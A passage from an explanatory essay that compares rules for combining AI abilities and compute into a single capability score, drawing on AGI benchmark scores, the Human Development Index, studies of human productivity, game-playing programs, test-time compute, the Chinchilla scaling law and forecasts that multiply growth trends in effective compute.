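| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 16% |
| 10⁻³ | 4% | 31% |
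| 10⁻² | 9% | 39% |

Raising the floor to 10⁻³ doubles GPT-5's score from 16% to 31%, although the model is no better at anything. A floor of 1%, which is not high for tests this coarse, gives 39%. The 16% is therefore not a useful measurement of GPT-5, because it depends so heavily on the choice of floor.

The combined measure is less sensitive to the floor, because half of its range lies above p = 0, where a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. It would be about 22% with a true zero and 29% with a floor of 10⁻³, compared with the 24% that Fourati reports. However, the range from −1 to 1 is also a choice, and extending it further below zero would lower the score.

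Nearly all of the gap between 58% and 16% comes from the single zero, in long-term memory storage. Across the other nine abilities, GPT-5's average is 64% and its geometric mean is 59%. Those nine scores are uneven, but not enough for the choice between the two rules to matter much.

A later version of Fourati's paper supports this. It applies the combined measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores at least 23% on each, with an average of 72% and a combined score of 67%. Fourati warns that these benchmarks leave out abilities such as continual learning, so the 67% doesn't measure progress towards AGI.

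The geometric mean also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. The average of the five is 80%, but Fourati's geometric mean, with the same floor, is 6%. That would be a misleading score for a model that knew so much science and history. If he had combined all the parts instead of starting from the ten totals, GPT-5 would have had many more zeros.

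### Improving the weakest ability

Fourati makes his strongest point with a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage instead of 0% and is otherwise identical. Its average rises only from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. If memory is what keeps AI from doing long projects, the change in the geometric mean is a better guide to how much more useful the new model would be.

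But the geometric mean gives most of the credit for the first small gain in an ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 1% would lift its overall score from zero to 39%, and raising it from 1% to 30% would add only another 16 points. In practice, an assistant that remembers one instruction in a hundred is about as unreliable as one that remembers none.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, yet be severely limited by its amnesia. (With Fourati's floor, the system's geometric mean would be 25% and its combined score about 38%.) They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its overall horsepower. This is a weakest-link theory of intelligence, but their score is a sum. They defend the total only as a convenience and recommend publishing a system's full profile alongside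 it.

The profile is better than either number for most purposes, because it shows that GPT-5 has a memory problem and neither 57% nor 16% does. But it can't replace a combining rule in an argument about growth, because a claim that intelligence will double only makes sense if intelligence is measured as a single number.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise unevenness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability definition with taking its list from an established theory, but notes that whoever applies the definition still chooses the weights and the combining rule.

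### Newer models

The two scored models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, are old by the standards of late 2026. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from their table in November. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* covers newer models, and its index rises from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the index is a single number, so it can't show whether the newer models are more balanced.

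Newer results also undermine one of Fourati's arguments. He noted that GPT-5's combined score of 24% was close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where one version scored about 18% and another about 10%. He took this as evidence that his measure captured something real. By the spring of 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on the same test. If it still couldn't store long-term memories, its combined score could not have been above about 38%, however good it was at everything else. The earlier match was probably a coincidence, since with so many benchmarks, some were bound to give a figure near 24%.

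GPT-5.5 was still extremely uneven. It scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on the successor test, which requires a model to work out unfamiliar environments over many steps. The average of the two scores is 43%, while their geometric mean is 6%. But a low geometric mean doesn't show how hard the weakness will be to fix. A weakness that looks like a fundamental limit under a strict rule can shrink quickly, as it did when scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 18% to 85%.

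### The Human Development Index

The United Nations faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which rates countries on life expectancy, education and income. For 20 years the index was the average of the three. In 2010 the UN switched to the geometric mean. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that it did so because the average treated the three as perfect substitutes, so a country could make up for short lives with high incomes.

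NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defence of the change, argues that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement in it should count. A reply, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agrees that perfect substitution was a dubious assumption. But it shows that, with the data held constant, the new rule substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, so their scores fell, as GPT-5's did, without anything getting worse.

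In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, the economist Anand (2018) objects that the new rule gives more weight to the same gain in life expectancy where people are already rich and educated. Suppose two countries both score 0.6 for life expectancy, but one scores 0.9 for both education and income while the other scores 0.3 for both. If life expectancy rises to 0.7 in each country, the old index rises by 0.033 in both. The new index rises by 0.041 in the rich country, about twice the 0.020 rise in the poor one.

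This is a serious objection to an index of human welfare, since a longer life should presumably be worth as much in a poor country as in a rich one. It does not apply to a product formula for intelligence, which predicts that extra compute helps a well-informed system more than an ignorant one. The UN could settle its question by deciding what it valued, but whether compute and knowledge reinforce each other is a factual question about how AI systems work.

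### Workarounds as evidence of substitution

Some evidence already comes from how people use models that lack an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Developers make up for the lack of long-term memory by putting everything a model might need, such as an entire codebase, into its working memory, and for unreliable recall by letting the model search for facts.

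Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create false confidence because they hide the underlying weakness. In a combining rule, though, a successful workaround counts as substitution. GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories but still got full marks for mathematics, and millions of people found it useful. If usefulness were the product of the ten scores, that zero would have made it useless. So for short tasks, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of memory must be fairly high.

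The right value of p seems to be much lower for long tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that relying on working memory is inefficient and expensive, and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. A model without long-term memory might be excellent at answering a legal question and nearly useless at running a case for a year. If so, no single value of p is right for the model. The average may be roughly right for the first job and the weakest-link rule for the second.

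Fourati also appeals to evidence that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and that people reason less well when their working memory is poor. The working-memory evidence is relevant because it suggests that one ability can limit another. The other evidence shows only that abilities are correlated, which would also be true under a sum.

For some jobs, the user can decide that strength in one area must not make up for weakness in another. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tests an AI research assistant and tolerates defects in at most 3% of the memos its lawyers have reviewed. In his invented results, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses is defective, and so are 18 of 200 about reasonable notice. If the firm handled ten times as many of the first kind, the overall rate would be about 1.3%, well within the limit, but 9% of the memos about reasonable notice would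 still be defective. The sensible policy is to use the assistant for termination clauses but not for reasonable notice. This requires a separate score for each topic and no rule for combining them.

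## What does the evidence from people and AI systems show about how the factors combine?

No published experiment varies knowledge, inventiveness and compute separately and measures how much useful work results. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who differ in several abilities and from AI systems whose developers changed one input at a time.

### The output of scientists

Scientists differ far more in how much they publish than in how fast they run or talk. The physicist William Shockley, who later promoted eugenics, tried to explain why in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. The rates were very lopsided, but their logarithms roughly followed a normal distribution, or bell curve.

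Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes eight abilities: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop, writing it up adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with any changes the journal wants. Failing at any one of these can stop the paper, so he multiplied the abilities together. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers. If the abilities were added instead, the scientist would publish only 50% more. Multiplication also explains the bell curve, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal distribution.

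In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, the physicist Clarence Zener (1968) tried to work out how many factors there were. He assumed that each factor was equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, so with n independent factors the average output is 1/2ⁿ of the highest possible output. In Shockley's data, 161 men at the Los Alamos laboratory had published 258 papers, or 1.6 each. With three factors the maximum should be eight times that, about 13 papers, and the curve Zener calculated from this fits the data closely. He was especially pleased to get three because he had told students for years that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

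Zener's three factors look a lot like inventiveness, knowledge and compute, if vigour means the amount of thinking someone does. But Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, used more factors for other data, with seven for 1,539 clinical chemists and eight for 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*. He attributed most of the extra factors to the researchers' surroundings, such as their facilities and colleagues. That is plausible, but the choice of eight depended on the most productive author, who had written 345 papers beyond the first, 149 times the average. Zener picked the smallest number of factors, n, for which 2ⁿ was larger than that ratio. If that author had written 50 fewer papers, the same method would have given seven.

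In *Giftedness and Genius*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen (1996) defined genius as high ability times high productivity times high creativity. He argued that each trait may follow a bell curve, but that multiplying them produces a distribution with a very long upper tail, where the geniuses are. He called the chapter a "think-piece" and its contents speculative.

The main example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who taught himself mathematics and had large gaps in his knowledge. His Cambridge colleague G. H. Hardy rated mathematicians' natural ability out of 100, giving himself 25 and Ramanujan 100. For their total contributions to mathematics, he gave himself 35 and Ramanujan 85. So exceptional inventiveness made up for a lot of missing knowledge, but Ramanujan also rediscovered known results, and while still at school he was dismayed to learn that Euler had found one of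 them 150 years earlier.

Examples of geniuses can't show that ability, productivity and creativity multiply, because people at the very top would tend to be high in all three even if the traits simply added.

### Skewed output without a product of abilities

A long upper tail can also come from a single ability, if output rises steeply with it. Shockley himself suggested that an inventor's output might depend on how many ideas the inventor can keep in mind at once. Suppose that an invention combines four ideas. Someone who can hold four ideas in mind has one combination to try, but someone who can hold six has 15, and someone who can hold eight has 70.

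Luck can have the same effect if it compounds. Zener described equally able entrepreneurs whose ventures each have an even chance of multiplying or dividing their capital by some factor. If the factor is two and everyone starts with $1,000, after ten ventures the typical entrepreneur still has $1,000, while about one in a thousand has more than $1 million. Something similar could happen in science, where a successful paper attracts money and collaborators that make the next one easier. Because this process multiplies the effects of luck over time, it doesn't support a formula that multiplies abilities.

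Skewed output is therefore consistent with abilities multiplying together but doesn't show that they do. A better test measures two traits separately and checks whether having more of one increases the benefit of the other.

### Ability and motivation at work

Psychologists have long taught that job performance is ability times motivation. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested this on 40 samples totaling 8,507 people, mostly using raw data from the original researchers. For each sample they predicted performance from ability and motivation alone, then added the product of the two and checked how much the prediction improved.

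Adding the interaction between ability and motivation to the model raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58. Ability accounted for 60.1% of the variation in performance that the full model explained, motivation for 30.5% and their interaction for 9.4%. The interaction's share was 17% in the 19 samples that measured performance on the job, but only 2.3% in laboratory tasks. It was 12.2% in published studies and 2% in unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured results that supported the theory that ability and motivation multiply.

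The direction of the interaction was inconsistent too. Van Iddekinge and colleagues could compare the effect of ability at low and high motivation in 67 analyses. Ability mattered noticeably more at high motivation in 23, noticeably less in 17, and about equally in 27.

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues objected in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression* (2021) that the method can make a true product look like a sum. They simulated performance as a pure product, yet adding the interaction term raised the share of variation explained by only 0.01, according to the online supplement to a reply by Van Iddekinge and colleagues. In the reply, Van Iddekinge and colleagues dispute how the simulation was set up.

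Simple arithmetic shows why a product can look additive, though. Suppose that performance really is A × M, and that everyone's ability and motivation are between 9 and 11. The additive formula 10A + 10M − 100 is then almost perfect:

| Ability | Motivation | Product | Additive formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 80 |
| 9 | 11 | 99 | 100 |
| 11 | 11 | 121 | 120 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

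The additive formula fails badly only in the last row, which describes someone employers rarely see. In their reply to critics, *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues accept that the multiplicative formula would hold for someone with no ability or no motivation, but say that such people don't get hired or don't stay. They also applied the critics' preferred test to 69 sets of data and found no significant interaction in 90% of them. Many of the individual studies were too small to detect a modest interaction, which makes this result less decisive.

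The effect of ability rose only from 0.22 among people with low motivation to 0.25 among those with high motivation. If ability and motivation simply multiplied, the effect of ability would be proportional to motivation, so the highly motivated group would have had only about 14% more of it. The difference might be that small among people who all turn up to work every day, or the questionnaires might have measured motivation badly. An employer has little reason to prefer a multiplicative model based on these data, but the two factors might still multiply over a wider range of motivation.

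Schools may differ from workplaces. Meyer, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) report in *Conscientiousness and cognitive ability as predictors of academic achievement* that conscientiousness and cognitive ability reinforce each other in pupils' achievement.

### Knowledge and search

The closest human parallel to trading knowledge for compute is the difference between recognising a situation and thinking it through. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) divides expertise into stored mental representations and the ability to run simulations with them. A firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire immediately knows what to do, but one who faces an unusual rescue has to imagine where to attach a harness and whether it would injure the person.

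The same preprint describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Most of the amateurs had no expertise in the subjects they were asked about. They did well partly by considering many factors that could make a prediction true or false. This is good evidence that careful reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. But the amateurs could read the news and already knew a great deal about how governments behave.

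Game-playing programs allow a much cleaner test, because programmers can change a program's knowledge without changing how far it searches. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search four moves ahead (two by each side) examines 35⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 million. A program with enough knowledge to consider only the five most promising moves at each step examines 5⁴, or 625. If it never discards the best move, its knowledge has replaced more than 99.9% of the search.

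*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) describes the two extremes of the trade-off between search and knowledge. A program with perfect knowledge could play the best move without searching, and a program that could search every line to the end of the game would need no knowledge. Neither is possible in chess, so every strong chess program needs some of both.

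Strong programs have combined knowledge and search in very different proportions. When AlphaZero played a thousand games of chess against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The thousandfold difference exaggerates how much search AlphaZero's knowledge replaced, because its large neural network needed far more operations per position than Stockfish's simpler evaluation did.

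Removing search from a trained program shows how much search contributes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) tested AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. With search, its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That was still close to the rating of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

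Later work in chess got further without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games whose moves Stockfish had evaluated. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But its knowledge came from Stockfish's searches, so the researchers had mostly moved the search from the game to the training.

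### Jones's exchange rate

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can replace how much search. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and trained programs like AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The experiment worked roughly like this:

1. Train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, and record the compute used.
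2. Let each network search more or less before each move, and record that compute too.
3. Have the resulting players compete, and give each an Elo rating.
4. Find the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same rating.

A tenfold increase in training compute allowed Jones to cut inference compute about fifteenfold with no loss of strength. The rate stayed roughly constant over the range he tested, so a hundredfold increase in training would replace about 225 times as much inference. If T is training compute and R is inference compute, then all players with the same value of

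T^1.2 × R

are about equally strong. This is a weighted product, in which neither input becomes harder to replace as the mixture changes.

The exchange rate also determines which kind of compute is more efficient to add. Suppose training takes 10,000 units of compute and each game takes 15. Raising training compute to 100,000 units would cut the compute per game to 1 unit. The savings would make up for the extra 90,000 units after about 6,400 games, so a company with millions of users should train more, while someone who needs one very good answer should use more compute on inference.

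There are limits to trading training compute for inference compute. A program has to run its network at least once per move, and extra training can't reduce inference below that. Once a program plays perfectly, more compute of either kind can't improve its play. Jones found that the compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Networks played barely better than random until their compute passed a threshold, which also rose with the size of the board.

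Hex is unusually favourable to this sort of substitution because its rules, like those of chess and Go, give the program a perfect simulator.

### Thinking time in language models

Language models can spend inference compute by thinking for longer or by making several attempts. The effect of making several attempts follows from simple probability. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

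1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

When success is rare, the chance of solving a problem at least once is close to p × n, where p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt then needs only about a tenth as many attempts for the same overall chance, so ability and compute multiply almost exactly. This approximation fails once success becomes likely, because the overall chance can't exceed 100%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

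Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found large gains of this kind. One model solved 15.9% of a set of real programming problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. These gains depend on picking out the correct attempt. Tests could do this automatically for the code, but when the researchers relied on majority votes or another model's judgement, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Producing more ideas therefore helps a system much less if it can't recognise the good ones.

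Inference compute can also replace model size, at least on easier problems. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra compute to search for and revise its answers to mathematics problems. On problems where it already had a reasonable chance of success, the small model could outperform one 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, spending the compute on a larger model worked better. The exchange rate between inference compute and model size therefore depended on how difficult the problem was for the model, whereas Jones's exchange rate stayed constant across the range he tested.

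Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length, extended the range of problems on which extra thinking helps, but the returns still diminish. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of Chollet's ARC test with a limited budget, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The extra compute roughly halved its errors, a useful gain but far smaller than the increase in compute.

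The following year Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made a model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning whenever it was about to stop. This often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off as they kept extending its reasoning. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain was two more correct answers.

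Thinking longer sometimes makes a model's answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models simple questions with distracting details. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model has to count the fruits. Some models gave the irrelevant probability more weight the longer they reasoned. A product of positive factors can't fall when one of them rises and the others stay the same, so this result conflicts with any formula in which more compute always helps.

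In the 2026 evidence, the benefit of compute also depends on the kind of task. Extra thinking barely helped in Li's test of factual knowledge, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports that compute brought large gains on well-structured problems but that models remain weak at open-ended research. Inference compute thus seems to substitute well for other strengths only when a model has the relevant knowledge and can check its answers.

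### The Chinchilla scaling law

There is more precise evidence about training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

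L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The constants A, B, α and β are estimated from the data. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

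Training compute is roughly the product 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, a relationship that Roberts and colleagues also used. The errors caused by having too few parameters and too little text, however, add up. Increasing only one of the two leaves the error from the other unchanged, and the total error can't fall below that amount.

The size of the floor depends on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published values didn't fit the original data well, and estimated new ones:

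L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table uses the new constants to compare three ways of using a thousand times as much compute. It leaves out the 1.82 of loss that no model can remove.

| Change | Error from model size | Error from data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Chinchilla) | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
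| 1,000 times the parameters | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 times the text | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| 32 times as much of each | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.046 |

All three changes use about the same compute, but the balanced one leaves just over half as much error as the others. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have an error of 0.075. A developer could reach the same error with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute by increasing both inputs together.

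If errors add, a severe shortage of either input is enough to ruin the result, unlike a sum of abilities, where someone can do without one of them. The two error terms have the same form as a generalised mean with p at about −0.36, which makes the elasticity of substitution between model size and data about 0.74. Substitution is therefore harder than in a product, where the elasticity is 1, but much easier than under a weakest-link rule, where it is 0. The estimate also doesn't require a unit for intelligence, because it depends only on which combinations of size and data give the same loss.

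A model performs worse for the same compute if it has too many parameters for its training data, as DeepMind's older model Gopher did. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two models used similar amounts of compute, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic subjects and Gopher scored 60%.

The law is weaker evidence about knowledge, inventiveness and compute. Training text supplies knowledge, but parameters store facts as well as methods of reasoning, so model size can't be used to measure inventiveness. The law also describes average prediction error, but Roberts and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and data differs between factual questions and code. The law does show that if the supply of useful text stopped growing, developers could keep adding training compute, but with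 smaller and smaller gains.

### Capability as training compute

A simpler model from 2022 leaves out knowledge and inventiveness entirely. It holds that the capability of the best brains and AI systems is proportional to the total compute they use while learning:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps. For a brain, C depends on the number of synapses (connections between neurons) and T on how long the animal takes to mature. The model's supporting evidence is a ranking of animals and AI systems, including these:

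| System | Operations used in learning |
| --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Person | 10²⁵ |

The order is sensible, and such a simple calculation is impressive for covering both roundworms and language models. The calculation also led to a fairly bold forecast, a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. But a ranking can't show that capability is proportional to compute rather than, say, its logarithm.

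Where people rank depends on how we count the operations in a brain. The figure of 10²⁵ assumes the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations a second for about 30 years. Neurons fire only about once a second on average, and counting only the signals they send gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A person's total would then be 10²³, a third of GPT-3's. Converting sparse signals into the denser arithmetic of computers is reasonable, but nobody knows the conversion rate well enough to say when a machine has matched a brain.

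Even with the higher figure, compute is a poor guide to how capable an individual system is. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the model's figure for a person, but GPT-4 got only 27% on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Compute could still limit what a system can do, but something else would then determine how close the system gets to that limit.

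The original comparison also contains an extreme counterexample, the computers securing the Ethereum cryptocurrency. Over several years they performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the figure for a person, but learned nothing because they had no data to learn from and no learning algorithm. The model avoids this problem by covering only successful systems whose size and data are in reasonable proportion.

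That restriction probably explains much of the model's success. Large brains and expensive AI systems usually also have a lot of experience and good learning algorithms, because evolution rarely produces, and companies rarely build, systems that use so much energy without benefiting from it. Compute can therefore predict capability well even if knowledge and inventiveness are equally important, just as hours of training might predict runners' speeds in a group where everyone is healthy. The same restriction made it hard to detect whether ability and motivation multiply in employees, because the data didn't include people with almost no ability or almost no motivation.

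The model's explanation of human success also depends on knowledge. Some whales may have more synapses than people. Under the model, they achieve less because they learn for a shorter time and learn less from their environment, while people benefit from language, which gives them access to what earlier generations learned. Both explanations are plausible, but the one based on language relies mostly on knowledge (K) and hardly at all on compute (C).

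### The rule that fits each case

No single rule fits all of this evidence. The inputs usually substitute for each other over a moderate range, but when one is very scarce they become complements, meaning each is useful only with enough of the others.

| Inputs | Over the range tested | At the extremes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability and motivation at work | A sum fits well, but so might a product | Someone with none of either presumably achieves nothing |
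| Training and search in Hex | Weighted product | The network must run once, and perfect play can't improve |
| Chance of success and number of attempts | Product while success is rare | No chance of success stays at zero |
| Model size and training text | Somewhat stricter than a product | Either one alone leaves a floor |
| Stored facts and thinking time | Very little substitution | Thinking can't supply an obscure fact |

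The strongest evidence that the factors multiply comes from the game Hex and from repeated attempts at a problem. In both cases the goal is clear and success is easy to check reliably, so they are much more like mathematics and programming than medicine or politics. The Chinchilla law covers a far broader range of human knowledge and shows less substitution between factors.

Formulas with a constant elasticity, including K × I × C, fit this pattern poorly. In a plain product, a system with a thousandth of the knowledge can always catch up by using a thousand times the compute. The evidence supports this substitution only when the system already knows enough for the extra compute to be useful. An exchange rate measured in well-balanced systems will therefore tend to overestimate how much compute can help a system with very little knowledge or inventiveness.

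## How do forecasts from scaling multiply separate trends?

Forecasters usually multiply yearly growth rates that they can look up, such as how fast chips are getting cheaper, how fast companies are increasing their spending on them and how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. They rarely try to multiply knowledge by inventiveness, and none of the trends they use has to involve AI improving itself. Multiplying the growth rates gives a forecast of effective compute. Forecasting intelligence from that takes a second step, for which there is much less evidence.

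### Ten times a year

The estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold a year comes from three figures. Computing per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together they give:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The DeepMind researchers round this down to 10. The report's first author discusses the same material for a wider audience in an essay, Genewein (2026), *What comes after AGI?*. According to *Что будет после AGI*, a Russian news story about the essay, he estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 6 a year and effective compute by a factor of 10 or more. If effective compute grew exactly tenfold, spending would grow by a factor of 2.2 if algorithms improved threefold, but only 1.1 if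 they improved sixfold. If spending grew by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improved sixfold, effective compute would grow by a factor of 22.5, more than twice the researchers' figure of 10.

Multiplying the first two trends is safe, because the compute a company can buy is its budget times the compute it gets per dollar. Their product, 3.75, is also close to the observed growth in compute for the largest training runs, about 4 times a year.

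The figure for algorithms is less certain. The DeepMind researchers cite two image-recognition studies for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these studies found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of only 1.7 times a year. If algorithms improved at that rate instead of 3 times a year, effective compute would grow 6.4 times a year.

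Spending is the trend least likely to last. Growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies a budget by about 9,500 in a decade, which would turn $12 billion a year into $114 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy today. AI companies already spend far more than $12 billion. Genewein's more cautious estimate, which allows for physical and economic limits, still has the number of AI agents the world could run growing more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold in ten years. If hardware improved 1.5 times a year and algorithms 3 times, together they would supply a factor of 3.4 million over the decade, and spending would have to rise about 300-fold to make up the rest of the billionfold gain. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, no extra spending would be needed.

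### A billion-dollar task for $1,000

The DeepMind researchers also forecast the cost of work that AI can already do. They leave out spending growth, since a bigger budget doesn't make a task cheaper. Multiplying the yearly gains from hardware (1.5) and algorithms (3) gives 4.5, which they round down to 4. After ten years, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost $1 billion / 4¹⁰, or about $950.

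Sam Altman gives a much faster rate in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the task after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | $16,900 |
| 4 times (DeepMind) | $950 |
| 4.5 times (DeepMind before rounding) | $290 |
| 10 times (Altman) | 10 cents |

Altman's example is a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Prices can fall faster than costs, however, because companies compete for customers and get better at running their models. The DeepMind researchers cite prices falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year but use the slower rate for their forecast. That is sensible for a ten-year extrapolation, because a company can cut its profit margin only so far.

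The forecast would be remarkable even at the slowest rate in the table, but it applies to a fixed task. Access to today's AI could become cheaper without AI becoming more intelligent.

### From effective compute to capability

Developers can use extra effective compute to run more copies of a model or to train a better one. Multiplying the trends works well for forecasting the number of copies. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, the world could run 10 billion copies for every one it runs today, or 100 million if each copy needed 100 times as much compute.

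To predict how much better models will get, forecasters have to estimate how much capability the extra compute adds. Aschenbrenner (2024) did this in *From GPT-4 to AGI* by looking at past models. He estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) between GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high schooler. In *Situational Awareness*, the series that includes this chapter, he expected compute and algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year. Together they would make effective compute grow tenfold a year, which matches DeepMind's estimate.

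He also counted "unhobbling", meaning changes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. With these gains, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* spells out the inference that if five orders of magnitude took models from a preschooler's level to a high schooler's, five more should produce a model that outperforms people with PhDs.

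By late 2026 this forecast looked good in mathematics but much less good in everyday research, where no model had met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Whatever happens in 2027, one past jump in capability can't establish that the next increase in compute of the same proportion will improve capability as much. The size of the past increase is also uncertain, since the range from 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude spans a factor of about 32 in compute. Unhobbling is even harder to express as compute. *situational awareness summarized part 1* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate of about 2 orders of magnitude, with what he acknowledged were very large error bars.

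*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) converts compute into capability at a similar rate. It counts each thousandfold rise in effective compute as one "GPT-sized" jump, like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At tenfold growth a year, each jump takes three years, so capability rises at a steady pace while compute grows exponentially. A 10-billion-fold rise amounts to slightly more than three jumps.

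### Inputs that multiply, gains that add

Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources expresses the same relationship as a formula. By resources he chiefly means training compute, data and inference compute. On a logarithmic scale, DeepMind's three trends add:

log(1.5 × 2.5 × 3) = log 1.5 + log 2.5 + log 3

| Trend | Multiplies effective compute each year by | Adds to its logarithm (base 10) |
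| --- | --- | --- |
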